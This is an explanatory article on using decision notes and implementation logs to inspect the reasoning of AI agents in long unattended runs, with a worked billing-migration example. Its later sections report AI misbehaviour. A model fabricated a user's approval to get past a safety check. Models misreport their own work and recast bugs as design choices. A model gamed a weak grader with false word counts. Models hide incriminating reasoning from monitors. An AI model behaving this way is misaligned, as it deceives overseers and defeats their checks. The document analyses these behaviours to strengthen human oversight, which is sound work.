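# Decision and implementation notes as a way to inspect an AI agent's reasoning in long runs

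## What decision and implementation notes are, and why people ask for them

Decision notes are short entries in which an AI agent states a choice it made, its reason and usually the options it rejected. Implementation notes are a running file of such entries, along with departures from the plan, trade-offs and open questions. People ask for them mostly when they leave an agent to work alone for hours or days, because nobody is watching as it makes choices.

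Suppose an engineer wants to move customer records from an old billing database to a new one. She gives an agent a specification in the evening and goes home. The specification assumes that no two customers share an email address, but overnight the agent finds 312 pairs of accounts that do. It could merge each pair, keep only the newer account, load both and flag them, or stop and wait for an answer. It loads and flags both, then carries on, and by morning the import scripts and invoice templates depend on that flag. The engineer returns to finished work, unaware that the agent had to make this decision.

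Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), written by Thariq Shihipar of its technical staff about one of the company's recent models, treats such moments as a normal part of the work. Shihipar calls the gap between what the user has told the agent and what the code and the world actually contain "unknowns". Each time Claude meets one, it has to guess what the user would want, and longer jobs bring more of them. Planning doesn't catch them all, because some turn up deep in the implementation. Shihipar therefore asks the agent to keep a temporary file of the decisions it makes, partly to learn from it before the next attempt. Shihipar later shares the file with colleagues, along with the specification and the prototype, to get their approval.

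An agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is one recorded action, such as reading a file or running a command. The model only produces text, so the software around it carries out each call and returns the result, and the model then produces the next call. In a long run, this loop continues for hours or days with little or no human attention. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes runs that last several days and suggests that developers use scheduled checks to monitor them.

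The context window has to hold everything the model can take into account at one time, including the instructions, the earlier tool calls and their results, and the model's own text. An overnight run can outgrow that space. One common remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of the session with a summary. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* mentions a version that summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. The agent loses whatever the summary omits unless it is also saved on disk. If the reason for the flag is lost this way, the agent can still see the flag in the code but has no record of why it is there.

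Anthropic has described a real failure of roughly this kind, in which a software bug kept dropping Claude's earlier reasoning from later requests. Claude went on working "without memory of why it had chosen" its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Compaction was not the cause, but the case suggests that an agent needs access to its own reasons as much as its supervisor does. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends free-form progress notes for work that spans several context windows, along with the change history in git, a version-control program. A model that starts with an empty window can read both and continue the work.

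### The five records of a run

A long run can leave five kinds of record, and they differ in who writes them, when, and who gets to read them.

| Record | Who writes it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, often with the user's corrections | Before the work starts | The user and the agent |
| Execution log | The software around the model | At every tool call | Whoever runs that software |
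| Reasoning trace | The model | Before it answers or acts | With closed models, users get a summary or nothing; with open-weight models, whoever runs the model |
| Implementation notes | The agent | During the run, entry by entry | Anyone who can open the file, including the agent |
| Final report | The agent | At the end | The user |

The plan in the billing case does not cover the duplicate accounts, because the agent wrote it before finding them. The execution log is the best evidence of what happened, since the model does not write it and cannot easily embellish it. It would contain the query that found the 312 pairs and the edit that added the flag. It would probably contain nothing about merging the accounts, because an option that the agent considers and drops usually leaves no tool call.

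The final report has a different weakness. It has to compress a night's work into a short message. Anthropic advises developers to have the model write it for a reader who saw none of the work, put the outcome first, and drop details that would not change what the reader does next. This is good advice for a closing message, but it means that the agent decides which details are unimportant, and the report will probably leave out the twentieth design choice of the night.

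Recent Claude models can also write progress updates between tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes these as notes to the person watching about what the model has just found and what it will do next. Users see only a summary of each update, usually a sentence or two, and only if they choose a setting that displays it. The model may skip updates, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, where an absent supervisor would want them most.

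Of the five records, only implementation notes have the stated purpose of capturing rejected options and the reasons for decisions while the work is still going on. The agent writes them through tool calls, so the execution log also shows when it made each entry. A reader can check whether the agent wrote a note before acting, just afterwards, or in one batch at the end.

### Why the reasoning trace often cannot serve

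The reasoning trace looks like the natural place to find out why the agent flagged the accounts. It is the text a model generates as its thinking before it answers or acts. *What Is Reasoning*, a blog post about how traces work, argues that the mechanism is ordinary. Developers train the model to write scratch work first, special markers separate that work from the answer, and a program routes it into a separate stream. Users can read the whole stream with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

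Even a complete trace can be hard to use. The same post says that the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, and that this is a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the reasoning for one response can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a night's work may take hundreds of responses. The two lines about merging accounts might be in the trace, but a reader would have to find them among a lot of arithmetic and several abandoned theories about a date format.

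Users of the leading closed models cannot even see the raw reasoning. Anthropic has no setting that returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but on the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the "thinking block" that would hold the summary has an empty text field by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens either. Developers have to opt in to get a summary, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes a similar arrangement in which developers can request summaries and receive an encrypted representation of the reasoning, which they pass back to continue the conversation.

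Anthropic encrypts its models' thinking blocks, so someone who inspects the transcript of a session cannot read them. The main reason it gives is to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. A competitor with access to a strong model's reasoning could copy many of its abilities without its safeguards. The company also points out that reasoning can contain private information, which a leaked transcript would otherwise expose. These are reasonable motives, but as a side effect, encryption also prevents supervisors from reading the reasoning, whether or not they would benefit from it.

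A summary is still worth having. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, but outsiders cannot check this because the original stays encrypted. A short summary may also omit the detail a particular reader cares about. The engineer wants to know about one choice among hundreds, and the summarising model has no information about which one.

She might try to get around all this by telling the agent to write its reasoning into the reply or a file, but with several current models this can stop the run. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 warns that instructions to echo, transcribe or explain the model's internal reasoning as response text can trigger a refusal, and it directs developers to the thinking blocks instead. Anthropic says Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 might also refuse for the same reason.

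Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common triggers for such refusals, including a scratchpad section for the model to fill in before it answers, a "reasoning" field in structured output or tool input, and a request for reasoning verbatim or in full. It also lists requests for the model's private notes "or a running log of its reasoning", and many people would use similar words to ask for implementation notes. The triggering words may also come from text the engineer didn't write, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a tool description or a skill (a file of instructions that the agent loads for a certain kind of job).

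This is a serious problem for an unattended run. When Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests, decline a request, developers can often have another model take over automatically. For this category, however, Anthropic recommends no substitute model and advises changing the prompt instead of retrying, so someone has to be available to change it.

### Asking for decisions instead of thoughts

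Under the same guidance, developers can still ask Claude what it did, what evidence supports its results and, briefly, why, which is what most supervisors need. A file of decisions and departures from the plan fits within that, and Anthropic's own field guide recommends one. The wording of such a request needs care, because "a log of decisions" and "a log of reasoning" differ only slightly.

A transcript of thought contains whatever the model wrote on the way to its choice, in order and including dead ends, and is not addressed to anyone. In a decision note, the model writes to a reader about one choice. Such notes are useful for much the same reason that committees keep minutes even when a recording exists. People who have to act on the meeting want to know what the members decided and why, and won't listen to three hours of tape. But whoever writes the minutes can leave things out or make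 the discussion sound more orderly than it was, and a model writing decision notes can do the same.

A good request can reduce it by asking for reasons that a reader can look up. For example, OpenAI says in *Using GPT-6* that instructions in skill files sometimes make the model pause or drift from what the user wanted. When this happens, OpenAI suggests asking the model to name the file, quote the instruction, briefly explain how it applies, and separate what the file explicitly requires from the model's own interpretation. The user doesn't need a transcript of the model's thought to check whether the quoted sentence is in the file, although the quotation alone does not establish that the sentence caused the pause.

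Software engineers asked one another for this kind of record long before they had agents. In 2011 the software architect Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record, a text file of one or two pages that a team keeps alongside its code for each significant design choice. Each record gives the context, the decision, its status, and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. Nygard was thinking of newcomers who find a puzzling choice in an old project and, without the reasons for it, have to accept or change it without understanding it. If the team later reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Some later templates added a list of the options the team had considered.

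After one night away from her own project, the engineer with the flagged accounts is in the position of Nygard's newcomer. She is worse off in one respect, because the newcomer could sometimes ask the colleague who had made the choice, while an agent that has lost the relevant part of its session to compaction can only produce a new explanation from whatever text remains. Handing the work to another model may also lose the reasoning. Anthropic states that only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read the thinking blocks that either of them produces, and OpenAI's models cannot reuse reasoning from a different model family. Notes in a plain text file avoid this problem because any successor can read them.

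### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the engineer did ask for notes and finds an entry in which the agent reports that 312 pairs of accounts share an email address. The agent writes that it loaded both accounts in each pair and set a flag, and that it decided against merging them because merging could destroy payment history. She can ask three separate questions about this entry.

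Accuracy is how well a note matches the recorded actions and results. The factual part of the entry is accurate because the execution log contains the query with its 312 pairs and the edit that added the flag. Plausibility is how convincing the stated reason sounds to a reader. Most engineers would find this one convincing, since losing payment history would be a serious mistake in a billing system. Faithfulness is how well the stated reason matches what caused the choice.

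Suppose the project also contains an old test that fails unless the new database has exactly as many rows as the old one. Merging the accounts would have made that test fail, and the agent kept both for that reason. Without the test, it would have merged them despite the payment history. One would try to find this out with a counterfactual test, by rerunning the decision without the row-count test. The note is then accurate and plausible but not faithful, because it leaves out the reason that decided the choice.

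If the engineer believes the note, she will keep the flag and build around it to protect the payment history. If she knew about the row-count test, she might delete it as a leftover from an earlier migration and have the accounts merged properly. Even if the stated reason is a sound argument for the design, it misleads her about what the agent responds to, and so about what the agent will do with the next database.

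A note can also be faithful without being accurate or convincing. A note that correctly gave the row-count test as the cause but put the number of pairs at 340 would be faithful about the cause and inaccurate about the facts. She might also find the test a weak reason for a design choice, and so trust the note less than the better-sounding one. Everyday usage blurs these terms. Anthropic's guide has developers tell the model to "report outcomes faithfully", but the examples that follow concern failed tests and skipped steps, so "faithfully" there means accurately.

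The three also differ in how hard they are to check. The engineer judges plausibility as she reads, even if she doesn't mean to. She can check accuracy in an hour or so using the execution log. The log may not help her much with faithfulness, because the agent could have made the same tool calls in the same order for either of the two reasons.

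## What the agent is asked to record, and when

An agent on a long run makes far more choices than anyone would want to read about, so whoever asks it for notes must decide when it should write an entry, what the entry should contain and who will read it. Developers have published several approaches since late 2025, and they differ most in when the agent writes.

### What triggers an entry

Thariq Shihipar's prompt in Anthropic's field guide has the narrowest trigger. Shihipar starts a fresh session, gives the agent the specification and any prototype, and asks it to keep a file called implementation-notes.md. If an edge case forces the agent to depart from the plan, it should pick the conservative option, log it under "Deviations" and keep going. The entry replaces a question the agent would otherwise have to stop and ask. In the billing case, this prompt rules out waiting for the engineer,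 and it probably favours loading both accounts and flagging them, since merging could destroy data. But Shihipar doesn't define "conservative", so an agent might instead keep only the newer account because the specification assumes unique email addresses.

OpenAI's equivalent requires notes in more situations. *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (Aaron Friel, 2025) describes the "ExecPlan", a design document that a coding agent follows and revises as it works. The agent must keep four sections current: Progress, Surprises & Discoveries, Decision Log, and Outcomes & Retrospective. It must record every decision in the Decision Log, including the reason for any change of course. As in Shihipar's prompt, the agent has to resolve ambiguities itself and move to the next milestone without asking what to do.

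Friel wants the agent to update the plan as it makes design decisions, but in practice the update can come later. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025), a guide to replacing old COBOL programs with the company's coding agent, has the user request an update after each meaningful chunk of work. By then the agent has already made its choices and written the code. The guide's example of an updated plan has new Progress and Outcomes sections but no Decision Log entries.

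A failed attempt is another useful point at which to have the agent write a note. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 spend a few days writing a program that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude kept a file called CHANGELOG.md, which Mishra-Sharma compares to lab notes. In the sample entry, the agent tries a numerical method called Tsit5, finds the equations too stiff for it and switches to Kvaerno5. (In a stiff system, some quantities change much faster than others, so methods like Tsit5 have to take tiny steps.) The two-sentence entry gives the failed option, the cause of the failure and the replacement. Mishra-Sharma wants failures recorded because later sessions would otherwise try the same dead ends again. Anthropic's variant of this advice is to tell the agent to update the file continuously.

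Two research proposals tie entries to events that the agent can't easily overlook. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) puts them in the messages attached to git commits, which are saved sets of changes. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) has the agent fill in a structured form, the Agent Execution Record, at every step of an investigation.

| Form | What triggers an entry | What goes in it | Main readers |
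|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation-notes file | An edge case that forces a departure from the plan | The option taken, under "Deviations"; no other fixed fields | The user, then colleagues who approve the work |
| ExecPlan: Decision Log | A design decision or change of course | Decision, rationale, date and author | Whoever continues the work, agent or human |
| ExecPlan: Surprises & Discoveries | An unexpected bug, behaviour or performance trade-off | Observation and evidence | Whoever continues the work, agent or human |
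| CHANGELOG.md | Progress or a failed approach | Status, completed tasks, failures and their causes, accuracy tables, known limitations | The agent's next session |
| Lore commit message | A commit | Constraints, rejected options, confidence, risk, reversibility, instructions to later editors, what the author did and did not test | Later agents that change the same code |
| Agent Execution Record | Every step, plus each new plan and the final verdict | Intent, observation and inference; rejected hypotheses in the verdict | Teams that compare many runs |

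### What the fields are for

Many of these differences come from who is expected to read the notes. Friel tells the agent to write for a complete beginner who has only the current files and the plan. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team whose agents write all its code, sometimes in single runs of more than six hours. The team saves its plans and decision logs alongside the code, but humans don't have to review changes before they go in, so many entries may never have a human reader. Vispute and Kadam have in mind a platform team with hundreds of investigations a day. Such a team might want to count how often the agent changes its plan after the first step, which requires every record to have the same fields.

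In *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, a shorter version of the template from OpenAI's Agents SDK repository, each Decision Log entry consists of the decision, the rationale, and a date and author. The agent can mention a rejected alternative in the rationale, but no field requires one. Entries for surprises have an evidence field, which Friel suggests filling with test output. Decision entries have no such field, although decisions are what a supervisor is most likely to question.

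In *Lore*, Stetsenko gives each rejected option its own line, with the reason beside it. The example is a fix for a web service that was dropping users' sessions during long operations. Its author rejected longer-lived login tokens because they would break a security policy, and a timed background refresh because of a race condition (a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first). In another line, the author warns later editors that the error handling is broad on purpose and that they should check the authentication service before narrowing it. Without this warning, an agent might well tidy up the code and bring the bug back. Every field is optional, however, so an agent can leave out any that are awkward to fill in.

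Vispute and Kadam's records also link each conclusion to the step it is based on. In their worked example, an agent investigates why clients can't connect to a database. It looks up the database's network name to rule out a naming fault, finds that one of three machines has stopped accepting connections, and revises its plan. It concludes that this machine ran out of memory. It also rules out a network fault, on the grounds that all the machines were reachable, and cites the first step as proof. But that step was only a name lookup, which returned three addresses and did not test whether the machines could be reached. Vispute and Kadam don't mention this gap, but a reader can find it quickly by checking the cited step. A bare statement that the network was fine would not have shown the reader where to look.

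### A sample entry

Suppose the engineer from the billing case asks an agent to build a service that emails invoices in the background. The service needs a job queue, software that holds tasks until a worker process is free to run them. The specification doesn't name a library, so the agent has to choose between two. The entry below is invented, including the libraries and numbers.

> *Invented entry, 02:14, before any change to the service's code*
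>
> - **Decision:** Use job-queue library A to send invoice emails.
> - **Why a choice came up:** The specification requires a queue but doesn't name a library.
> - **Reason:** A starts jobs sooner. In a latency benchmark, the median wait was 9 milliseconds with A and 41 with B.
> - **Evidence consulted:** I ran bench/queue_latency.py twice, each time with 10,000 empty jobs and one worker (output in bench/results.txt), and read the storage page in each library's manual.
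> - **Rejected option:** Library B was slower, but it saves waiting jobs to disk by default. A keeps them in memory unless someone changes a setting.
> - **What would reverse the choice:** I would switch to B if waiting invoices had to survive a restart and A was no faster than B when saving to disk.
> - **Not verified:** A with disk storage on, several workers at once, real invoice jobs, recovery after a crash.

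The evidence line is the easiest to check. The engineer can open the results file, look for two benchmark runs in the execution log and rerun the script. If the log has only one run, or the numbers in the file differ from those in the entry, the entry is inaccurate. She can also see how little the benchmark covered, since it used empty jobs and a single worker, which don't resemble a month-end batch of invoices.

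Once she has confirmed the figures, she can ask whether the stated reason matters. No customer will notice an email that leaves 32 milliseconds sooner, so the reason is accurate but poor for this service. She can see that only because the agent gave the actual numbers. If it had written "better performance", she would probably have accepted the reason without questioning it.

The rejected option lets her check whether the agent tested B fairly, because the log should contain the commands that installed and tested it. She can also see what she is giving up. A restart could wipe every waiting invoice, a much bigger problem than a short delay, and an entry with only a decision and a rationale could easily have left this out.

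She can then compare the reversal condition with what she knows and the agent doesn't. If the server restarts every Sunday night, the first half of the condition already holds, and someone should test A with disk storage. The condition is also a prediction about the agent, which she could check by adding the restart requirement to the specification, rerunning the decision and seeing whether the agent tests disk storage before it chooses.

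She can use the list of unverified points to decide what to test before the service goes live. She can also check the list and the 02:14 heading against the log. If the log shows a failed crash test that the agent left out, that would be a serious omission. These checks wouldn't establish that the agent chose on the basis of latency, since it might have run the benchmark to support a choice it had already made.

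### At the moment of choice, or at the end

At 02:14 the agent's context window still holds the output of both benchmark runs, the two manual pages and the sentence in the specification that leaves the choice of library open. By 06:00, compaction may have reduced all this to one line recording that the agent added a queue with library A. If the engineer asks for the decision log only then, the agent has to work from that line and whatever it can find on disk. It might write that it chose A "for performance and reliability". Performance is roughly right, but reliability is a stock reason for choosing a library, and in this case the manual pages suggested that A was the less reliable option.

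Rejected options are the details most likely to be missing from notes written late. If the agent tries an option and then undoes it, the tool calls remain in the execution log, but the finished code shows no sign of the attempt. An option it dismisses without trying, like merging the billing accounts, may not appear in either. Stetsenko similarly argues that larger context windows won't solve the problem, because a model can't recover a rejected alternative that nobody wrote down, however much text it can take in.

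Intentions are hard to recover later too, since an agent can make the same tool calls for different reasons. In Vispute and Kadam's example, the agent makes the same check in two runs, once because it is working down through the layers of the system and once because it has noticed a telltale code in the error message. The model's replies might show which reason it had, but it may not have stated its intention, or may have made one up afterwards. Vispute and Kadam conclude that the agent should record its intent while it works.

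This is a good argument for writing early, but Vispute and Kadam accept that the agent fills in the fields itself and may produce a tidy story or plausible filler at any point in the run. Their format also leaves some doubt about when the agent writes its intent. A single step record contains both the intent and the result of the tool call, so an agent that writes the whole record after seeing the result can adjust its stated intent to fit. It would be safer to have the agent write the choice and its reason before acting, and add the result as a separate entry, so that the supervisor can see what the agent expected as well as what it found.

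Commit messages fall somewhere between the two. Mishra-Sharma has the agent commit after every meaningful unit of work, so it usually still has the relevant material in context. One large commit at the end of a run is effectively a final report. The agent may never commit a failed approach, because it abandons the approach before there is anything worth saving. Lore then records the approach only if the agent remembers to list it as a rejected option when committing what worked.

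How the agent revises its notes also affects what they preserve. Nobody can quietly edit an old commit message, because git ties it to the change it describes. But a constraint also stays in the history after it stops applying, so Stetsenko proposes a command that lists constraints that may be out of date. An ExecPlan can instead lose its earlier content. When the scope of the work shifts, the shorter template has the agent rewrite the affected sections to keep the document coherent and add a brief note about what changed. This suits a successor who needs one consistent plan, but an investigator would rather have the outdated version, which still contains the agent's mistaken expectations. Saving each version in git preserves both the current plan and the earlier ones.

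In a 2025 GitHub exchange, Friel reported moving towards saving old plans but was undecided about whether this helps in the long term, because an old plan might confuse an agent.

None of these proposals includes a measured comparison of early and late entries. Vispute and Kadam are still planning their evaluation. Stetsenko suggests having two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with ordinary commit messages, and counting how often agents propose an approach that someone has already rejected. Until somebody runs such a trial, the argument for early entries depends on what is known about context windows and compaction. This argument seems strong enough to act on, since an early entry takes little work.

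### Choices the agent does not notice

All of these forms rely on the agent to decide what counts as a decision. Even with better timing, it can't write an entry about a choice it doesn't notice.

An agent following Shihipar's example prompt would not record the choice of job queue, because the specification named no library and so choosing A was not a deviation from it. Friel's instruction to record all decisions would cover the queue, but no agent can follow it literally. Every function name and default value is a decision of some sort, and a log of them all would be as unreadable as the execution log. In the same passage, Friel also refers to "key design decisions", which leaves the agent to judge which are key.

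In *Field Guide to Fable*, a talk about working with Fable, Shihipar presents implementation notes as a way to maintain human accountability by documenting unexpected decisions. But the agent and the engineer expect different things. The agent may round half a cent up because most of the code it has seen does so. It has no reason to record this as unexpected, but an accountant whose firm rounds half cents to the nearest even cent would want to know.

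Lopopolo reports that engineers on the OpenAI team require the agent to check the shape of incoming data but don't prescribe how. He writes that the model "seems to like" a library called Zod, which nobody on the team specified. An agent can choose a familiar library without comparing it with anything, and then it has no rejected option to record. Lopopolo also reports that Codex copies patterns already in the code, including poor ones. A retry limit copied from a neighbouring file affects the service as much as one the agent has thought about, but the agent is much less likely to record it.

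Omissions in testing are even harder to notice. For a while, the agent in Mishra-Sharma's project tested its program at only one setting of the cosmological parameters, so its tests couldn't detect many bugs. An agent that has overlooked the other settings can't list them as untested. The "not verified" line in the job-queue entry likewise contains only the gaps that the agent thought of.

Having the agent fill in a form at every step helps somewhat. With Vispute and Kadam's records, the agent must state its intent for each step, so a missing record is easy to notice, and their software can compare the records with an independent log of the tool calls. But in a single step the agent may write two hundred lines of code containing a dozen assumptions and state its intent only as "add invoice emails". A short decision log therefore doesn't mean that the agent had few decisions to make.

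The wording of the request can narrow the gap. It can define a decision by its effects, which are easier to spot than deviations or surprises, and it can schedule a second look. An invented request along these lines might run:

> Keep a file called decisions.md. Add an entry before you act on any choice that departs from the specification, fills a gap in it, or would take more than an hour to undo. Record the choice, the evidence you used, the options you rejected, what would make you reverse it, and what you have not tested. Before each commit, read through your changes and add any choices without an entry under "Late entries".

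The second look gives the agent another chance to notice the copied retry limit, since the number is in the code. The separate heading keeps reasons the agent worked out afterwards apart from those it wrote down beforehand. The method will still miss assumptions in how the agent understood the task, because the agent reads its changes with the same understanding. If it took "active customers" to mean people who logged in this year, and the engineer meant people with unpaid invoices, the code will look correct to it both times.

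### Rejected options and messages to the user

An instruction to record rejected options can conflict with other instructions in the same prompt. Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5 advises developers to tell the model that its messages to the user shouldn't narrate options it won't pursue. That is sensible in a chat window, where someone waiting for a result doesn't want to read about libraries the agent didn't use, but those rejected options may be the most valuable part of a decision note.

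The two instructions don't strictly contradict each other, because the advice covers messages to the user and the notes are in a file. But the engineer will read that file in the morning, so a model could reasonably treat it as user-facing and leave out the alternatives there too. The engineer who asks for the notes may never have seen the advice, since it may be in the developer's standing instructions. It is safer for her to state that the notes file should include rejected options even though the messages should not.

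The final report can then stay short. It only needs to name the file and repeat any entry that needs her answer. In the job-queue case, the question is whether waiting invoices have to survive a restart.

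## How a model produces a note, and what shapes it besides the decision

An agent writes a decision note the same way it writes code or a chat reply, by generating text one token at a time from what is in its context window. It can't look up why it made a choice, because neither the model nor the software around it keeps a separate record of the reason.

### From the context window to the file

Before the model writes the 02:14 entry about the job queue, the software assembles its input from the developer's standing instructions, the engineer's specification, her request for notes, the tool calls so far with their results, and the model's earlier reasoning if the software has kept it. The model then generates the entry. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, including those in the entry itself, so once the model has opened with the claim that library A starts jobs sooner, the rest of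 the entry will tend to support it. Finally, the model issues a tool call containing the text, which the software saves to a file.

An engineer who decides partway through a run that she wants notes should ask for them in the newest turn instead of editing the original prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that sending thinking blocks back after changing the standing instructions or an earlier message can cause an error.

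A model writing a note can draw on more than the text. As it processes each token, it computes internal values called activations, and its attention mechanism lets later tokens use them. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that a model reporting on its own work can draw on its original reasoning this way, including reasoning it never put into words. They don't yet know how much this helps. They hope to test whether models report more accurately on their own transcripts than on another model's. If there were no difference, models would probably be working out their reasons from the transcript, as an outsider would.

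Some evidence suggests that self-reports can be more accurate than an outsider's guess. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained language models on a decision task and measured how faithfully the models reported their own preferences. One 32-billion-parameter model reached a faithfulness score of 0.83 late in training, although it had not been trained to report on itself. Its score on the decision task rose only modestly over the same period, to 0.92, so better decisions alone do not explain the better reports.

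The same researchers also suggest that the reasons models give may match the real causes because models use common sense both to make choices and to describe them. A model can then state the right cause without any insight into how it decided. A correct reason for an ordinary engineering choice is therefore weak evidence of insight, because most such reasons are common sense.

### When the reasoning is missing

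After compaction, the model processes only the summary, so the activations from the original text are lost along with the words. An agent that writes its entry at 06:00 may therefore know no more about why it chose the queue than a different model that has just taken over the project. The engineer would have trouble noticing this from the entry, because "I chose A because" looks the same whether the agent could see the benchmark output or only a one-line summary.

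In other cases the reasoning never existed as text. An agent that uses a familiar library out of habit has no written reasoning to consult, even if it writes the note a minute later. A long reasoning trace doesn't always help either, because the model may have made its choice before writing most of it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept generating reasoning long after settling on an answer. It also cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well.

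Notes deserve more trust when the agent needed intermediate steps to do the task. An agent probably can't convert a tangled set of payment dates without such steps, so a note based on them has a good chance of reflecting what happened. But it can choose between two job-queue libraries immediately and write the arguments afterwards, so those arguments may not be the reasons for its choice.

### What else shapes the entry

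The stated plan is usually the most persistent text in the session, because it is there from the start and a compaction summary will probably restate it while dropping the details of how the work went. Suppose the billing plan includes a step to check the row count of every table, and the agent checks only the largest one. When the agent writes up the night's work, its context already contains the phrase "checked row counts" but may no longer show that it skipped the other tables. Researchers have measured this kind of drift towards the plan in agents' reports.

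Engineering conventions also shape the note. The model has learned from many design documents, in which engineers justify choices by speed, security or ease of maintenance and rarely admit that they used a library because it was the first one they thought of. These conventions also give an agent a respectable way to present a fault. Digital Applied (2026) summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the document describing the models' tests and risks, and reports that Mythos 5 was more likely to recast a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it. An agent can easily do this in a decision log. If a faulty import script drops the time zone from every payment, the agent might write that it chose to store dates without time zones for simplicity. The engineer would then see a choice she could disagree with, and might not realise that the script was broken.

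A required field creates a different problem, because the agent has to put something in it. If the template asks for a rejected option and the agent considered none, the easiest way to complete the entry is to name a well-known alternative and a stock objection to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a more serious example, which the company found while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. A safety check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model satisfied it with a made-up quotation from the user. Anthropic found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but the case shows a filled-in field is poor evidence that the event it records took place.

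The wording of a question can supply the content of the answer. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to get models to confess to quirks that researchers had implanted. When questioned, a control model that had learned from a teacher without a quirk also gave a specific and alarming confession, with details that came largely from the question. Similarly, "Which options did you reject?" presupposes that the agent rejected some, which may push it to invent them. The engineer can reduce this pressure by telling the agent to write "none considered" where that is true.

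Pressure to appear finished comes partly from the instructions. For unattended runs, Anthropic suggests telling Claude Fable 5 to end its turn only when the task is complete or it needs something that only the user can provide. The newer guide reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops early, for example with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, and suggests wording to prevent this. A list of unfinished work is inconvenient but accurate. An agent told not to stop with work outstanding will often do the work, as Anthropic intends, but it could also overstate what it has done. Telling the agent that it may finish with items listed as "not verified" would help.

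### Training pressure

Some of the pressure comes from training, before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that the company judges a model's main answer on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other criteria together. These signals can interact in ways that push the model towards unwanted behaviour. For example, some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

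Training can shape a decision note just as it shapes a model's other output. If a grader sees the notes and prefers ones that sound competent, training will favour competent-sounding notes, whether or not they give the real reasons for the choice. The companies' publications don't make clear how their graders treat a notes file written during a task, so it is hard to say how strong this pressure is.

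Developers have a reason to protect reasoning traces from the same pressure. They search the traces for signs of misbehaviour, and rewarding traces for looking good would make them less useful for this. Barak and colleagues at OpenAI describe traces as under no pressure except to help the model with its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that keeping traces useful for monitoring is a core goal of the company's research.

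This has only partly worked so far. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which it was told to try. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its thinking more reliably than almost all of Anthropic's earlier models, and treats this as weak evidence that the reasoning may become harder to monitor. If reasoning traces can become less informative despite this protection, there is little reason to expect notes written for a reader to be more candid.

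Models also reason about graders that nobody has mentioned to them. When Anthropic began reinforcement learning on Mythos 5.1, most of the long agentic coding episodes contained such reasoning. Anthropic doesn't think it leads to gaming in most cases. Anthropic also reported that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put its reasoning about being graded into words, so counts based on the text will miss some of it. A model that has learned to write for a grader may keep doing so in the engineer's notes file, and the grader's preferences may differ from hers.

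OpenAI has shown that rewards can favour apparent success over honest reporting. Its researchers trained a model on writing tasks that set a word count for each sentence, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged the results. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after a sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. In one letter, it marked the opening sentence "(12)" and later wrote that the sentence did not appear to have twelve words. As training went on, the model's accuracy improved according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger one. The bracketed numbers were in effect short notes by the model about its own work, and the training rewarded it for false ones.

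### How often models misreport their work

The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives figures for how often a model's final report contradicted what it had done. Anthropic ran a classifier over training episodes to find these contradictions. In a shared set of environments, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

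Results are very different when the work has gone badly. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5.

Sonnet 4.6 therefore has a rate of less than half a percent on one measure and nearly two thirds on the other. Much of the gap probably comes from the situation, because a model has little to misreport when a task has gone well, and every case in the summary test involves bad news. The strictness of the classifier must also account for some of it. Newer models do much better on both measures, but the summary test is probably more relevant to an engineer whose agent has run into problems all night.

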